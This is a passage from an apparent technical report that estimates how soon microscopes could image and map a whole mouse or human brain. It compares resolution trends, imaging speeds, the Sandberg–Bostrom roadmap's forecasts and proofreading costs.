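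STED, which Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed in 1994, uses two laser beams. The first makes dye molecules glow in a small spot, and the second, shaped like a ring, switches off all but those in the middle. PALM and STORM, introduced in 2006, make a few dye molecules flash at a time. Software finds the centre of each flash and builds up a picture over thousands of frames. MINFLUX, introduced in 2016, locates a single molecule by moving a ring-shaped beam around it and measuring its glow, which is dimmest when the molecule is at the beam's dark centre.

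Expansion microscopy instead improves resolution by swelling the specimen. A microscope that resolves 280 nanometres, like the one used for LICONN, reaches an effective resolution of about 62 nanometres with 4.5-fold expansion, about 18 with 16-fold and about 12 with 24-fold.

| Year | Method | Resolution within the image (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| From the 1870s | Ordinary light microscope | about 200 |
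| 2000 | STED, first demonstration | about 100 |
| 2005 | Structured illumination with bright light | 50 |
| 2006 | PALM and STORM | about 20 |
| 2015 | 4.5-fold expansion | about 62 |
| 2016 | MINFLUX | about 6 |
| By 2024 | 24-fold expansion | about 12 (calculated) |
| 2025 | 16-fold expansion (LICONN) | about 20 |

LICONN made dense tracing possible, although it is less sharp than MINFLUX, the sharpest method in the table. Tracing a brain requires the outline of every cell. MINFLUX and the flashing-dye methods slowly measure the positions of individual dye molecules, usually attached to a few chosen proteins, while LICONN stains proteins of all kinds and works with an ordinary type of microscope. Someone who tracked only the best resolution in light microscopy would have put the crossing at 2016, nine years before the LICONN team published its traced tissue, and would have picked the wrong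 technique.

Further expansion may not continue the trend. Collins and colleagues warn that expansion can distort tissue over long distances and that the gels can tear during handling. A human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long, so it would have to be cut up. Their comparison of microscopes assumes that 24-fold expansion will work with fast instruments built by other groups, a combination they call speculative. They also consider a microscope with voxels so small that 4.5-fold expansion would be enough. If it works, better optics could replace some of the expansion.

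### X-rays

X-rays have shorter wavelengths than visible light and pass through thick tissue. A lab can rotate a block of brain in the beam and compute a three-dimensional image without cutting it. The image is about equally sharp in every direction. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2007 scan of a fruit fly larva's brain that took half an hour and resolved about one micrometre, which was sharp enough to show individual neurons but probably not synapses. X-ray microscopes had already reached 30 nanometres on other specimens.

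X-ray imaging of brain tissue has improved quickly since then. In 2020 Aaron Kuan and colleagues traced neurons in fly and mouse tissue at resolutions just below 100 nanometres, and by 2025 Carles Bosch and colleagues had reached resolutions below 40 nanometres in stained mouse tissue. These resolutions are still too coarse to follow the thinnest axons reliably by their membranes. Zanichelli and colleagues regard X-ray microscopy as an emerging technology and expansion microscopy as more mature. They think the main advantage of X-rays is that they allow thicker slices, which means fewer cuts and simpler reconstruction.

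The smallest distance X-rays could resolve fell from one micrometre to 40 nanometres in 18 years, halving about every four years. At that pace, X-rays would reach 10 nanometres in the early 2030s. That is a guess based on two results from different kinds of instrument, and the radiation dose rises steeply as resolution improves. Even if it is right, X-rays would only add another way to get images that electron microscopes can already provide.

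### What the roadmap said about resolution

Sandberg and Bostrom's table comparing the methods available in 2008 is rearranged here, with all lengths in nanometres. A dash means they gave no separate figure for depth.

| Method | Width (nm) | Depth (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), unfrozen tissue | over 5,500 | – |
| MRI microscopy | 3,000 | – |
| Near-infrared microspectroscopy | 1,000 | – |
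| All-optical histology (a laser removes each layer) | 700 | – |
| X-ray microtomography | 470 | – |
| Knife-edge scanning light microscope | 300 | 500 |
| Magnetic resonance force microscopy | 80 | – |
| Structured illumination | 50 | – |
| X-ray microscopy | 30 | – |
| Atomic-beam microscopy (not yet built) | 10 | – |
| Near-field optical microscopy | 5, with a question mark | – |
| Electron microscope, knife inside | 1–20 | 50–70 |
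| Electron microscope, ion beam | 1–20 | 30–50 |
| Electron microscope, slices on tape | 5 | 40 |
| Electron microscope, tilted slices | 1 | 50 |
| Scanning electron microscope, single image | 1–20 | – |
| Transmission electron microscope, single image | under 1 | – |

They also list array tomography, in which technicians stain the same slices repeatedly to map different molecules and then image the slices with an electron microscope at 1 to 20 nanometres.

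The table compares instruments at a single moment and gives no dates, so it can't show a trend. It also mixes resolution with pixel size. The 470 nanometres listed for X-ray microtomography is the pixel size of the 2007 fly scan, but the same chapter gives that scan's actual resolution as about 1,000 nanometres.

From this comparison Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that for emulation at level 5 or any coarser level, "we appear to have already achieved the resolution requirements". The remaining work was to handle the tissue and data and to scale the methods up to large brains. Yet they write in their closing discussion that emulation at the level of neurons and synapses needs "relatively modest increases in microscopy resolution", and they do not explain the difference.

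Perhaps they had different instruments in mind. According to the chapter on scanning, all the main electron microscope methods had shown enough resolution to map connections except the one with a knife inside the microscope, which needed a modest improvement. Or the closing remark may have survived from an earlier draft, since the report grew out of a white paper that they had circulated before the workshop. The scanning chapter is the better guide because it names the instruments and gives their figures. Later work also supports it, as the fly connectome came from an electron microscope with voxels close to those the workshop had asked for.

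The chapter was much too optimistic about how soon the brain could be mapped. It said a detailed connectome of the brain, particularly of the connections between cortical minicolumns, should be possible "in the very near future" with the knife-edge microscope or the tape-collecting slicer. Seventeen years later, the largest densely mapped piece of any mammal's brain was a cubic millimetre.

None of the roadmap's six appendices contains a trend in microscope resolution. Appendix B fits exponential curves over time to the speed and price of processors, memory and disc drives. Appendix C plots the size of neural simulations over time and finds too few data for a reliable trend. The others cover estimates of the brain's computing capacity, the history of the idea, alternatives to destructive scanning and a glossary. People who cite the roadmap for a curve showing when scanners become sharp enough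 are therefore mistaken.

### Kurzweil's curve for scanners outside the head

A well-known chart of brain-scanning resolution covers noninvasive scanners, not microscopes. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published it as *Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning* in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It plots resolution in millimetres on a logarithmic scale. The data came from an economic study of CT scanners, the head of a medical imaging company, and a 2000 paper on imaging the human head with an unusually powerful MRI magnet.

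Kurzweil drew a fast trend from such data. AuntMinnie's *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence*, a report from a radiology news site, quotes a prediction, which Kurzweil called conservative, that people would be able to reverse-engineer the brain within 25 years. It supports this with a trend in which the resolution of non-invasive scanning doubles every year. A magazine article from 2000, quoted by mez (2001) in the mailing-list post *RE: trends in brain imaging*, specifies that the doubling is "per unit volume". If the number of voxels in a given volume doubles every year, each voxel's width halves only every three years, so a reader who missed that detail would expect progress three times as fast.

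In the same discussion, Leitl, who later took part in the Oxford workshop, put the best MRI resolution of a human head at about 0.25 millimetres within the image (*Re: trends in brain imaging*, 2001). Under the slower version of the trend, five halvings in 15 years would have brought that to about 8 micrometres by 2016. But *Digital tissue and what it may reveal about the brain* (Morgan and Lichtman, 2017) reports that methods for mapping connections across a whole human brain were still limited to a resolution of about a cubic millimetre. That is a trillion times the volume needed to map synapses. Even if the smallest resolvable volume halved every year, closing the gap would take 40 years.

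The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kurzweil, because an MRI scan that maps connections is coarser than one that only shows anatomy. But non-invasive methods remained far from the trend. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues reported that non-invasive methods of recording brain activity still could not resolve single neurons.

The physics of MRI explains much of the shortfall. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, each halving of voxel width cuts the signal relative to the noise by a factor of eight. Scanning for 64 times as long would make up for that, but a living person cannot lie still for that long. Engineers can use stronger magnets and better detectors instead, but five halvings would require them to make up for a loss of more than 30,000-fold. At about 8 micrometres, the curve would also have reached the limit set by the movement of water molecules.

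Besides relying on MRI, Kurzweil expected tiny robots inside the brain to reveal how it works at the level of cells, according to *The Singularity is Far* (Linden, 2011), a neuroscientist's critique. That proposal needs a forecast for nanotechnology, which can't be derived from the trend in MRI scanners.

We can infer little about destructive scanning from the failure of Kurzweil's trend, because a slice of preserved brain presents none of the obstacles that limit a scanner outside a living head. Electron microscopes were already sharp enough when Kurzweil plotted the trend. Even if MRI resolution began to double every year, a destructive scan of a human brain would be no closer, because electron microscopes would still have to image about 10²¹ voxels.

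## How long would it take to image a whole brain?

A single electron microscope, even one of the fastest now used to map brains, would need about 200 years to image a mouse brain and nearly 500,000 years to image a human one. Estimates of a few years or decades therefore assume hundreds or thousands of microscopes working at once. Some also assume that the microscopes could skip most of the tissue, or that a much faster kind of light microscope will become able to produce sharp enough images.

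### Ten cubic millimetres of visual cortex

Sandberg and Bostrom start with a much smaller task than imaging a whole brain. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle. Neuroscientists had known this for decades but still disagreed about the wiring behind it. To work out the wiring for just a few of these cells, researchers would have to trace parts of more than a hundred neurons, whose branches spread through about 10 cubic millimetres of tissue. At 5×5×50 nanometres per voxel, that volume contains 8×10¹⁵ voxels.

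In 2008, microscopes that image the exposed face of a block of tissue recorded about 100,000 voxels per second. At that speed, imaging a whole brain would take roughly 2,500 years. These microscopes were slow because technicians can stain a whole block only lightly, so the beam has to stay on each point for about 10 microseconds to get a clear signal. Technicians can stain slices again after cutting them, which reduces the time to about one microsecond per voxel and the total to roughly 250 years.

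Imaging the slices coarsely first would save far more time. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that researchers following chosen neurons would then need full resolution for perhaps a thousandth of the tissue, which would cut the imaging time from 250 years to three months. The prototype slicing machine would take about as long to cut the block. Coarse imaging would save much less time for a whole-brain connectome, which has to include every neuron.

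### A human brain in under four years

A human brain contains 1.1×10²¹ voxels by the roadmap's count. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that only a tenth of them, 1.1×10²⁰, need full resolution, because microscopes could image the insides of cell bodies and the white matter (the brain's bundles of long axons) more coarsely. They then imagine 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each, with every beam recording a million voxels per second. Together these would record 10¹² voxels per second and finish in 1.1×10⁸ seconds, or about three and a half years.

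The roadmap offers no measurement to support the assumption that only a tenth of the brain needs scanning at full resolution. Without that assumption, the same machines would need about 35 years. The calculation also leaves out the time for the coarse imaging. If the coarse images had pixels four times as wide, they would take a sixteenth as long as a full-resolution scan of the whole brain, which would add about two years and bring the total to nearly six. The calculation also assumes that the microscopes never stop. If they ran 65% of the time, a full-resolution scan of the whole brain would take 54 years.

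Slicing the brain also takes time. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that 1,000 machines, each ten times as fast as the 2008 prototype, would need three and a half years. Imaging only some of the tissue wouldn't shorten this, because the machines would still have to cut the whole brain.

It is unclear whether slicing machines have become ten times faster. The prototype could cut about 0.11 cubic millimetres a day. Collins and colleagues cite a later machine that collected more than 4,000 slices a day, each about a square millimetre, or 0.16 cubic millimetres in total. Another group has reliably cut slices of 3×3 millimetres with a wider knife. A machine that cut slices that large at the same rate would cut 1.44 cubic millimetres a day, and 1,000 of them would slice a human brain in a little over two years. That would meet the roadmap's target, but the speed and the slice size come from different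 machines.

### Did the 1,000-beam microscope arrive?

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that a 1,000-beam microscope "appears reachable within the next ten years", or by about 2018. They had good reason to expect fast progress, because chip makers wanted to draw finer circuits than light allows, and several companies and research groups were developing machines to do this with hundreds or thousands of electron beams. Such a machine is essentially a scanning electron microscope, so adapting it to take pictures looked straightforward.

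A single beam is slow because it records one pixel at a time. *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* calculates that one beam recording 20 million pixels per second would need almost 25 years to image a cubic millimetre with 4-nanometre voxels, even without pauses. In a multibeam microscope, one scanner sweeps 61 beams over the slice together. A detector picks up the signal from each beam separately, so one sweep produces 61 neighbouring images that form a hexagon, as *Morphomics via next-generation electron microscopy* describes.

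A later model has 91 beams, and ZEISS, its manufacturer, still gives that as the maximum in *Volume EM with Multibeam Array Tomography*. A rival system from Delmic has 64. The forecast number of beams was therefore more than ten times too high, but the forecast peak speed was much more accurate. The figures below for the 91-beam peak and the 61-beam sustained rate come from *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* (Zheng, Own and colleagues, 2024).

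| Measure | Roadmap's forecast | Microscopes since |
|---|---|---|
| Number of beams | 1,000 | 61, later 91 |
| Peak rate (million voxels per second) | 1,000 | 1,800, with 91 beams |
| Sustained rate, with stage moves and other pauses | 1,000 (no pauses allowed for) | 190, with 61 beams |
| Average over a whole project | 1,000 (no pauses allowed for) | about 67, with 61 beams |

The last row is based on the imaging of the cubic millimetre of human brain, which Collins and colleagues report took one 61-beam microscope 326 days. If each of the roadmap's 1,000 microscopes sustained 190 million voxels per second, they would need about 18 years to image a tenth of a human brain and more than 180 years to image all of it.

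The 91-beam microscope reaches its peak rate by spending only 50 nanoseconds on each pixel, a twentieth of the time the roadmap allowed. Fast scans are noisy, and the noise causes tracing errors. In *SmartEM*, Meirovitch, Chandok and colleagues (2025) scanned the same slices of mouse cortex repeatedly, spending from 25 to 1,200 nanoseconds on each pixel, and had software outline the cells each time. The outlines became more accurate as the time per pixel increased, up to about 800 to 1,000 nanoseconds. An expert had chosen 800 nanoseconds when another team first imaged these slices with a multibeam microscope. At that setting, 91 beams would record only about 114 million pixels per second, not counting pauses.

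The right amount of time to spend on each pixel depends on the sample. The 61-beam microscope in the table spent 200 nanoseconds. *Multi-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy for High-Throughput Imaging in Connectomics Research* points out that better staining would shorten this time, because each beam would need fewer electrons per pixel. Better stains could therefore speed up a scan as much as extra beams would.

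### Moving the beam instead of the tissue

A transmission electron microscope sends electrons through the slice, and a camera captures each image all at once rather than pixel by pixel. Each image covers only a tiny area, so imaging one square millimetre takes about 10,000 moves of the stage that holds the slice, and the stage needs time to settle after each move. In the system that imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, the microscopes spent at most about 15% of their time taking pictures.

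Zheng and colleagues got around this by moving the beam. Magnetic deflectors above the slice shift the beam to a neighbouring spot, and deflectors below it bring the image back onto the camera. The microscope takes a three-by-three grid of images before the stage has to move. This doubled the share of time spent taking pictures to more than 30%. The microscope records 900 million pixels per second while the camera is exposing and about 300 million on average, three times the rate of the earlier system with the same camera.

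The team achieved part of the gain by cutting the exposure for each image from 120 to 40 milliseconds, which made the images noisier. Software traced small test volumes about equally well at both exposures, although the team compared the results only by eye.

Imaging more spots per stop will not bring another threefold gain. The deflectors can reach up to 44 spots, but the images get worse towards the edge, and stage movement already takes only 4% of the time. Changing slices now takes about 35%, because the machine has to advance the tape, find the right area and refocus. Larger slices would save time because the same amount of tissue would need fewer changes.

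The projection of 37 days for a cubic millimetre is based on four of these microscopes running 65% of the time. If they ran non-stop, it would take 24 days. In practice, one or two of the four were usually out of use for repairs or testing, and Zheng and colleagues still needed better software for long unattended runs, so 65% is not a cautious assumption.

### Light-sheet microscopes

A light-sheet microscope shines a thin sheet of laser light through transparent tissue from the side. Only the layer it lights up glows, and a camera facing that layer records all of it at once. The sheet then moves to the next layer. The method suits expanded tissue because expansion dilutes the tissue enough to make it transparent.

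The sharpest light-sheet microscopes can image only a short way into a sample. A team at Berkeley solved this with a method called VIPS, which removes tissue once it has been imaged. The microscope images the top of the gel, a sheet of ultraviolet light dissolves that part, and the microscope then images the layer beneath. The researchers had just published the method in *Science* when they described it, in Berkeley Lab's *VIPS pass new imaging method offers unprecedented access* (2025), as a step towards mapping all the connections in a human brain.

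Collins and colleagues report using the method to image a block containing a mouse's olfactory bulb, swollen twofold in every direction, in ten days with one microscope. The block corresponds to about 32 cubic millimetres of original tissue, far more than anyone has imaged with an electron microscope at the resolution needed for synapses. The microscope averaged about 700 million voxels per second. But each voxel covered 28×28×67.5 nanometres of original tissue, which was fine enough to reconstruct axons but too coarse for some dendrites and synapses.

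Expanding the tissue 4.5-fold would shrink the voxels to 12.4×12.4×30 nanometres, which Collins and colleagues assume would be enough. Imaging the same block would then take about 114 days. They also consider two light-sheet microscopes with coarser optics, which would need 24-fold expansion. They leave out an even faster microscope built at the Allen Institute, which can image 50 cubic centimetres of expanded tissue a day. Its voxels are at least a micrometre wide, so 24-fold expansion would shrink them to about 42 nanometres at best.

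No one had yet traced all the neurons in a piece of tissue imaged in any of these ways. The LICONN team traced all the neurons in a piece of expanded tissue, but used a much slower microscope, which took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a full cubic millimetre would take more than nine months, about as long as with a 61-beam electron microscope.

### What $100 million of microscopes could do

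To compare the methods fairly, Collins and colleagues work out how long each would take if a project spent $100 million on microscopes alone.

| Microscope | Basis for the speed | Number | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multibeam (61 beams) | Measured on 1 mm³ | 25 | 17.5 years | 42,000 years |
| Transmission, before beam deflection | Measured on 1 mm³ | 400 | 3.75 years | 9,000 years |
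| Transmission, with beam deflection | Projected, running 65% of the time | 200 | 0.69 years | 1,667 years |
| Light sheet, 24-fold expansion (slower model) | Hypothetical combination | 833 | 0.27 years | 654 years |
| Light sheet, 24-fold expansion (faster model) | Hypothetical combination | 962 | 0.16 years | 388 years |
| VIPS light sheet, 4.5-fold expansion | Hypothetical combination | 333 | 0.014 years | 34 years |

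Collins and colleagues make an arithmetic error in their figures for beam deflection. If four microscopes image a cubic millimetre in 37 days, each one images about 0.21 cubic millimetres a month. Collins and colleagues use 0.3, because they divided the number of months by four instead of multiplying it by four to get the time one microscope needs per cubic millimetre. With the correct figure, 200 microscopes would need about one year for a mouse brain and 2,400 years for a human one. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in 2025, repeats the original numbers.

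The rows also differ in how much downtime they include. The measured times for electron microscopes include whatever interruptions occurred, and the beam-deflection figure allows for 35% downtime. The light-sheet figures assume the microscopes run continuously. If they too ran 65% of the time, VIPS would need about 52 years for a human brain and eight days, instead of five, for a mouse brain.

Even with the slip corrected, VIPS would take 34 years, about a seventieth of the time beam deflection would take. The largest part of that advantage comes from its coarser voxels, each with eight times the volume of the electron microscope's. A VIPS microscope also records voxels about 3.4 times as fast, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from its lower price and the assumption that it never stops.

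Electron microscopes might also narrow this gap by using coarser voxels. Zheng and colleagues note that software can still align and trace images well after they are reduced to 8 or 16 nanometres per pixel. Recording at 8 nanometres instead of 3.6 would cut the number of pixels almost fivefold. But images recorded at 8 nanometres would differ from sharper images reduced afterwards, so someone would have to test whether they can be traced equally well.

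These totals leave out slicing, which is a particular problem for light microscopes. Collins and colleagues say there is not yet a reliable way to cut up a brain for expansion, either before or after swelling it. The 34-year estimate for a human brain therefore depends on a reliable cutting method that does not exist yet and on voxel sizes that nobody has tested with this microscope.

### A faster electron microscope from surface physics

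The most interesting new candidate since that comparison is photoemission electron microscopy, a technique more than 50 years old. Ultraviolet light shines on the whole sample and knocks electrons out of its surface, and lenses project the electrons onto a camera. Physicists and chemists mostly use the technique to study materials. According to *A new window into the brain* (2025), a team from Diamond Light Source, the University of Chicago and other institutions has adapted it to map connections between neurons.

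The method captures a whole image at once, as a transmission microscope does, but the slices can lie on solid silicon instead of a fragile film. The team used commercial instruments to image stained brain slices sharply enough to see synapses. They also used an ultraviolet laser to show that the method could record more than a billion voxels per second without overheating the tissue, but only at coarser resolution. The beam-deflection microscope already records 900 million pixels per second during an exposure, so the new method is not yet clearly faster. Faster cameras would give it an advantage if the team can make the images bright and sharp enough to use them.

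Kevin Boergens and colleagues started work on the method in 2022. UIC Today's *Super-fast microscopes may help researchers map entire mouse brain* explains that existing electron microscopes are too slow for the hundreds of thousands of slices in a mouse brain. The upper limit on volume is still about one cubic millimetre, according to *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*.

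Faster microscopes will not necessarily be used to image bigger brains. In The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Davi Bock, whose lab imaged the fly brain, describes plans to use high-throughput electron microscopy for many smaller projects requested by researchers without such microscopes, instead of for one larger connectome.

### Can microscopes skip nine-tenths of the tissue?

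One team applied the roadmap's idea of imaging coarsely first and finely later to a larval zebrafish brain. They imaged it in several rounds at rising magnification, using each round's images to choose the regions for the next. *Optimization of negative stage bias potential for faster imaging* reports that only the selected regions were imaged with 4-nanometre pixels. This works well for following particular neurons, but it doesn't show that a tenth of the tissue is enough for a complete connectome.

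SmartEM, developed mainly at Harvard and MIT, comes closer to testing that. The microscope first scans a whole area quickly. A neural network then marks the places where tracing software would probably make a mistake, and the microscope immediately rescans them more slowly. Meirovitch and colleagues trained the network by imaging the same tissue quickly and slowly, having software outline the cells in both versions, and teaching the network to recognise the spots in the fast images where the outlines differed. Another network traces the final image, which mixes fast and slow pixels.

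For one piece of mouse cortex, the beam spent 75 nanoseconds on every pixel and another 800 on the 10% that it scanned again. The average was:

**75 + 0.10 × 800 = 155 nanoseconds per pixel**

The usual method needs about 1,000 nanoseconds for images of similar quality, so SmartEM was about 6.5 times as fast. Meirovitch and colleagues report that, across all their tests, SmartEM cut beam time about fivefold for a worm, sixfold for mouse cortex and sevenfold for human cortex.

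They then rescanned only 3% of another piece of mouse cortex, which brought the average down to 99 nanoseconds. On three dendrites from this piece, software correctly reconstructed 65% of the spines without help, compared with 67% in the earlier cubic millimetre of human cortex. People could repair all the spines that the software had broken off. The piece was only 118×102×3 micrometres, too small to measure how often the software wrongly joined two neurons, so the team could only check that no large neuron was badly affected.

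The 10% and the roadmap's tenth measure different things. SmartEM records every pixel at 4 nanometres and saves time by recording most of them quickly, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to record nine-tenths of the tissue with larger pixels. Meirovitch and colleagues have shown that most tissue doesn't need a slow scan, but they mention varying the pixel size only as a possible future improvement. It is still unclear whether most tissue can also be imaged with larger pixels. Grey matter is so full of thin axons that using small pixels for only a tenth of the tissue seems optimistic.

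If SmartEM's 6.5-fold saving applied to the roadmap's 35-year scan, though, the scan would take a little over five years, which is not far from the time hoped for in the roadmap. But the roadmap's scan also requires 1,000 beams per microscope, and SmartEM works on single-beam microscopes. The beams in a multibeam microscope all move together, so one can't go back to a difficult spot while the others carry on. Meirovitch and colleagues acknowledge that multibeam microscopes can't directly use some of their methods.

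A single-beam microscope with SmartEM records about 6.5 million pixels per second, so it would take about 30 of them to match one 61-beam microscope at its sustained rate. The developers mainly want to make connectomics possible for labs that can't afford a multibeam machine. Harvard Gazette's *Want to speed brain research?* reports that SmartEM scanned a worm in 200 hours instead of about 1,400. This roughly sevenfold speedup is larger than the fivefold one in the paper, perhaps because SmartEM can also avoid spending time on parts of the worm without nervous tissue.

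These figures cover only the time the beam spends on the tissue. Some of the same researchers later modelled the whole process in *Analysis of smart imaging runtime* (Athey, Sawmya and colleagues, 2025), including the time to move the stage, refocus and run the neural networks. With their default values and 10% rescanned, the beam time for one image falls from 144 seconds to about 29, a fivefold speed-up. But computing adds 29 seconds and moving to the next image adds 4, so the whole process is only 2.4 times as fast. If the computer works on one image while the microscope scans the next, the speed-up rises to about 3.1.

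Faster computers would recover much of the difference. In this model, a microscope that never had to wait for the computer would work about 4.5 times as fast as a conventional one. In experiments, though, Athey and colleagues found that rescanning took longer than the beam time alone would suggest, partly because the beam has to jump between scattered patches. An overall threefold speed-up would cut the roadmap's 35 years to just under 12.

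### How fast has imaging sped up since 2008?

Doubling time turns two speeds and two dates into a single rate of growth:

**doubling time = years between the two speeds ÷ log₂(later speed ÷ earlier speed)**

The doubling times below are the author's own arithmetic from the published speeds of single microscopes, in millions of voxels per second.

| Starting point | End point | Increase | Doubling time |
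|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, block face: 0.1 | 2024, beam deflection, average: 300 | 3,000-fold | 1.4 years |
| 2008, slices: 1 | 2024, 91 beams, peak: 1,800 | 1,800-fold | 1.5 years |
| 2008, slices: 1 | 2024, beam deflection, average: 300 | 300-fold | 1.9 years |
| 2008, slices: 1 | The same 300, counted to 2026 | 300-fold | 2.2 years |
| 2020, transmission microscope: 100 | 2024, beam deflection, average: 300 | 3-fold | 2.5 years |
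| 2008, slices: 1 | 2024, 61 beams, average over a whole project: 67 | 67-fold | 2.6 years |

Progress is slower still when measured by the volume of tissue imaged instead of the number of voxels. In 2008, one microscope recording a million voxels per second would have needed about 25 years to image a cubic millimetre. A beam-deflection microscope running 65% of the time should need about 148 days, which is a 63-fold improvement in 16 years, or a doubling in speed every 2.7 years. This gain is smaller than the 300-fold increase in the table because the newer microscope uses smaller voxels and the later figure includes downtime.

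Each of these comparisons is somewhat flawed. The 2008 speeds leave out stage movements and other pauses, so comparing them with an average from 2024 understates the progress. Comparing them with a peak rate leaves out the pauses in both years, but nobody can image a brain at the peak rate. Starting from the block-face microscopes makes progress look faster because it includes the switch from blocks to slices, which had already happened by 2008. A doubling time of about two years is a reasonable middle estimate.

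The trend in imaging speed depends heavily on the choice of instrument. For example, the roadmap describes a light microscope with a built-in knife that could already scan up to 200 million pixels per second in 2008. VIPS, also a light microscope, averages about 700 million, which implies a doubling time of almost nine years. But light microscopes became serious competitors mainly because expanding the tissue made each voxel cover much less of it, an improvement that a trend in voxels per second does not include.

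A single electron beam has hardly sped up. It recorded about one million pixels per second in 2008, and Meirovitch and colleagues still give the same speed, about 1,000 nanoseconds per pixel, as typical for connectomics. Almost all the progress came from using many beams, capturing whole images with cameras, and wasting less time between images. The beam-deflection microscope is already taking pictures nearly a third of the time, so eliminating every pause would make it only about three times as fast. Further doublings in speed would need faster cameras, more beams or shorter exposures.

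The forecast depends heavily on how quickly microscope speed doubles. A thousand beam-deflection microscopes running 65% of the time would need about 230 years to image a human brain with the roadmap's voxels. To finish in five years, each would have to be about 45 times as fast, which takes five and a half doublings. If speed doubles every 1.4 years from 2024, microscopes would be that fast in about 2032. If it doubles every 2.7 years, they would be that fast in about 2039.

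## What do cost trends imply for a mouse and a human brain?

If the cost of mapping each neuron keeps falling as fast as it has since 1986, a mouse connectome will cost $1 billion in about 2040 and a human one $100 billion in about 2060. Both dates are uncertain because the trend runs from a worm to a larval fish and includes no mammals. The best-known estimate for a mouse is $8 billion to $22 billion, most of it for proofreading, in which people correct software's mistakes. Better software could cut that cost enough to bring the mouse date forward by a decade or more. It would help less with a human brain, because imaging one with today's electron microscopes would cost hundreds of billions of dollars even if proofreading were free.

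### The Wellcome estimate

The Wellcome Trust's 2023 report *Scaling up connectomics* estimates what it would take to map a mouse brain with electron microscopes. It recommends a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, and estimates that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, restates the main costs, and Payne adds the cost of aligning and segmenting the images.

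| Step | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 5 years with 20 microscopes |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |
| Total | about $8–22 billion | up to 17 years |

The longest times add up to 22 years, so the 17-year maximum is possible only if some steps overlap. Proofreading makes up 86% to 95% of the total. Payne's figure of more than 95% holds across the whole range only if segmentation is left out.

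The imaging estimate requires faster microscopes than the largest projects have used. Each of the 20 microscopes would have to cover about 0.42 cubic millimetres a month for them to image 500 cubic millimetres together in five years. The 61-beam microscope that imaged a cubic millimetre of human brain covered 0.095 a month, and a beam-deflection microscope should cover about 0.21.

Most of that gap comes from voxel size. Schons gives the data volume as 500 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), which matches a mouse brain scanned with 10-nanometre voxels at one byte each. Each microscope would then have to record about 158 million voxels per second. A 61-beam microscope can sustain 190 million, although it averaged only about 67 million over the full course of the human project. So existing microscopes could do the job if they used larger voxels and were idle much less.

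Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar result, calculating that twenty 91-beam microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years of continuous operation. They also describe a project led by the Allen Institute that plans to use two such microscopes to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in five years. They estimate that 40 to 50 microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in the same time. But by their own figure for the brain's size, it would take 84 to 92, so they seem to have scaled up from one microscope instead of two.

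Wellcome's imaging budget of $200–300 million may also be too low. Twenty microscopes running nonstop for five years would log 876,000 hours, so the budget allows $230 to $340 an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues put the actual cost at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, depending on how fully a lab uses its microscope. At those rates, imaging would cost $0.9–4.4 billion. A facility that ran nonstop should be at the low end, but even $0.9 billion is about three times the top of Wellcome's range.

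### Why proofreading costs so much

One common type of segmentation software, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a cell and spreads outwards until it reaches what it classifies as a boundary. If it stops too early, for instance where a thin axon crosses a damaged slice, it leaves one neuron in two pieces. This is called a split error, and it removes connections from the map. If it leaks through a faint membrane into the next cell, it joins two neurons into one. This merge error adds false connections. Zanichelli and colleagues identify misaligned images as a leading cause of both errors.

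Even rare tracing errors add up. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if each layer is 20 nanometres thick. To have a 50% chance of following the whole axon without a mistake, the software could fail only about once in 72,000 images.

The number of errors grows roughly in proportion to the volume of tissue, because twice as much tissue contains twice the length of branches. Imaging time grows in the same way, but engineers have made microscopes hundreds of times faster since 2008. Better software has helped people check neurons, but it has not made them hundreds of times faster.

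Mouse neurons are also much bigger than fly neurons. Schons reports that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The 40-hour estimate is for the nearby branches of one axon from a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron in the cortex that is among the hardest to trace. At $10 an hour, 40 hours of proofreading costs $400, though Zanichelli and colleagues say a lab may pay a proofreading service $500 to $1,000. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 axons in the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons.

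At $400 each, the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $28 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because about 52 million of the neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are tiny and simpler to trace. Wellcome's range works out to $100 to $300 per neuron.

Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years may still be optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2019 project in which Alessandro Motta and others spent 4,000 hours on a block of mouse cortex measuring 90×90×60 micrometres. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take about two million person-years, so meeting Wellcome's figure would require working about 20 times faster.

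The cost depends almost as much on wages as on speed. A total of $7–21 billion for 100,000 person-years works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person per year. At $10 an hour, the same work would cost about $2 billion.

Proofreading a whole human brain manually would take far too much labour. Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they checked in the cubic millimetre of human cortex. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extrapolates this to roughly 300 billion person-hours for a whole brain, or a year of work for about 150 million people. The true figure could be higher, since the sample contained only part of each neuron.

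### Cost per neuron since 1986

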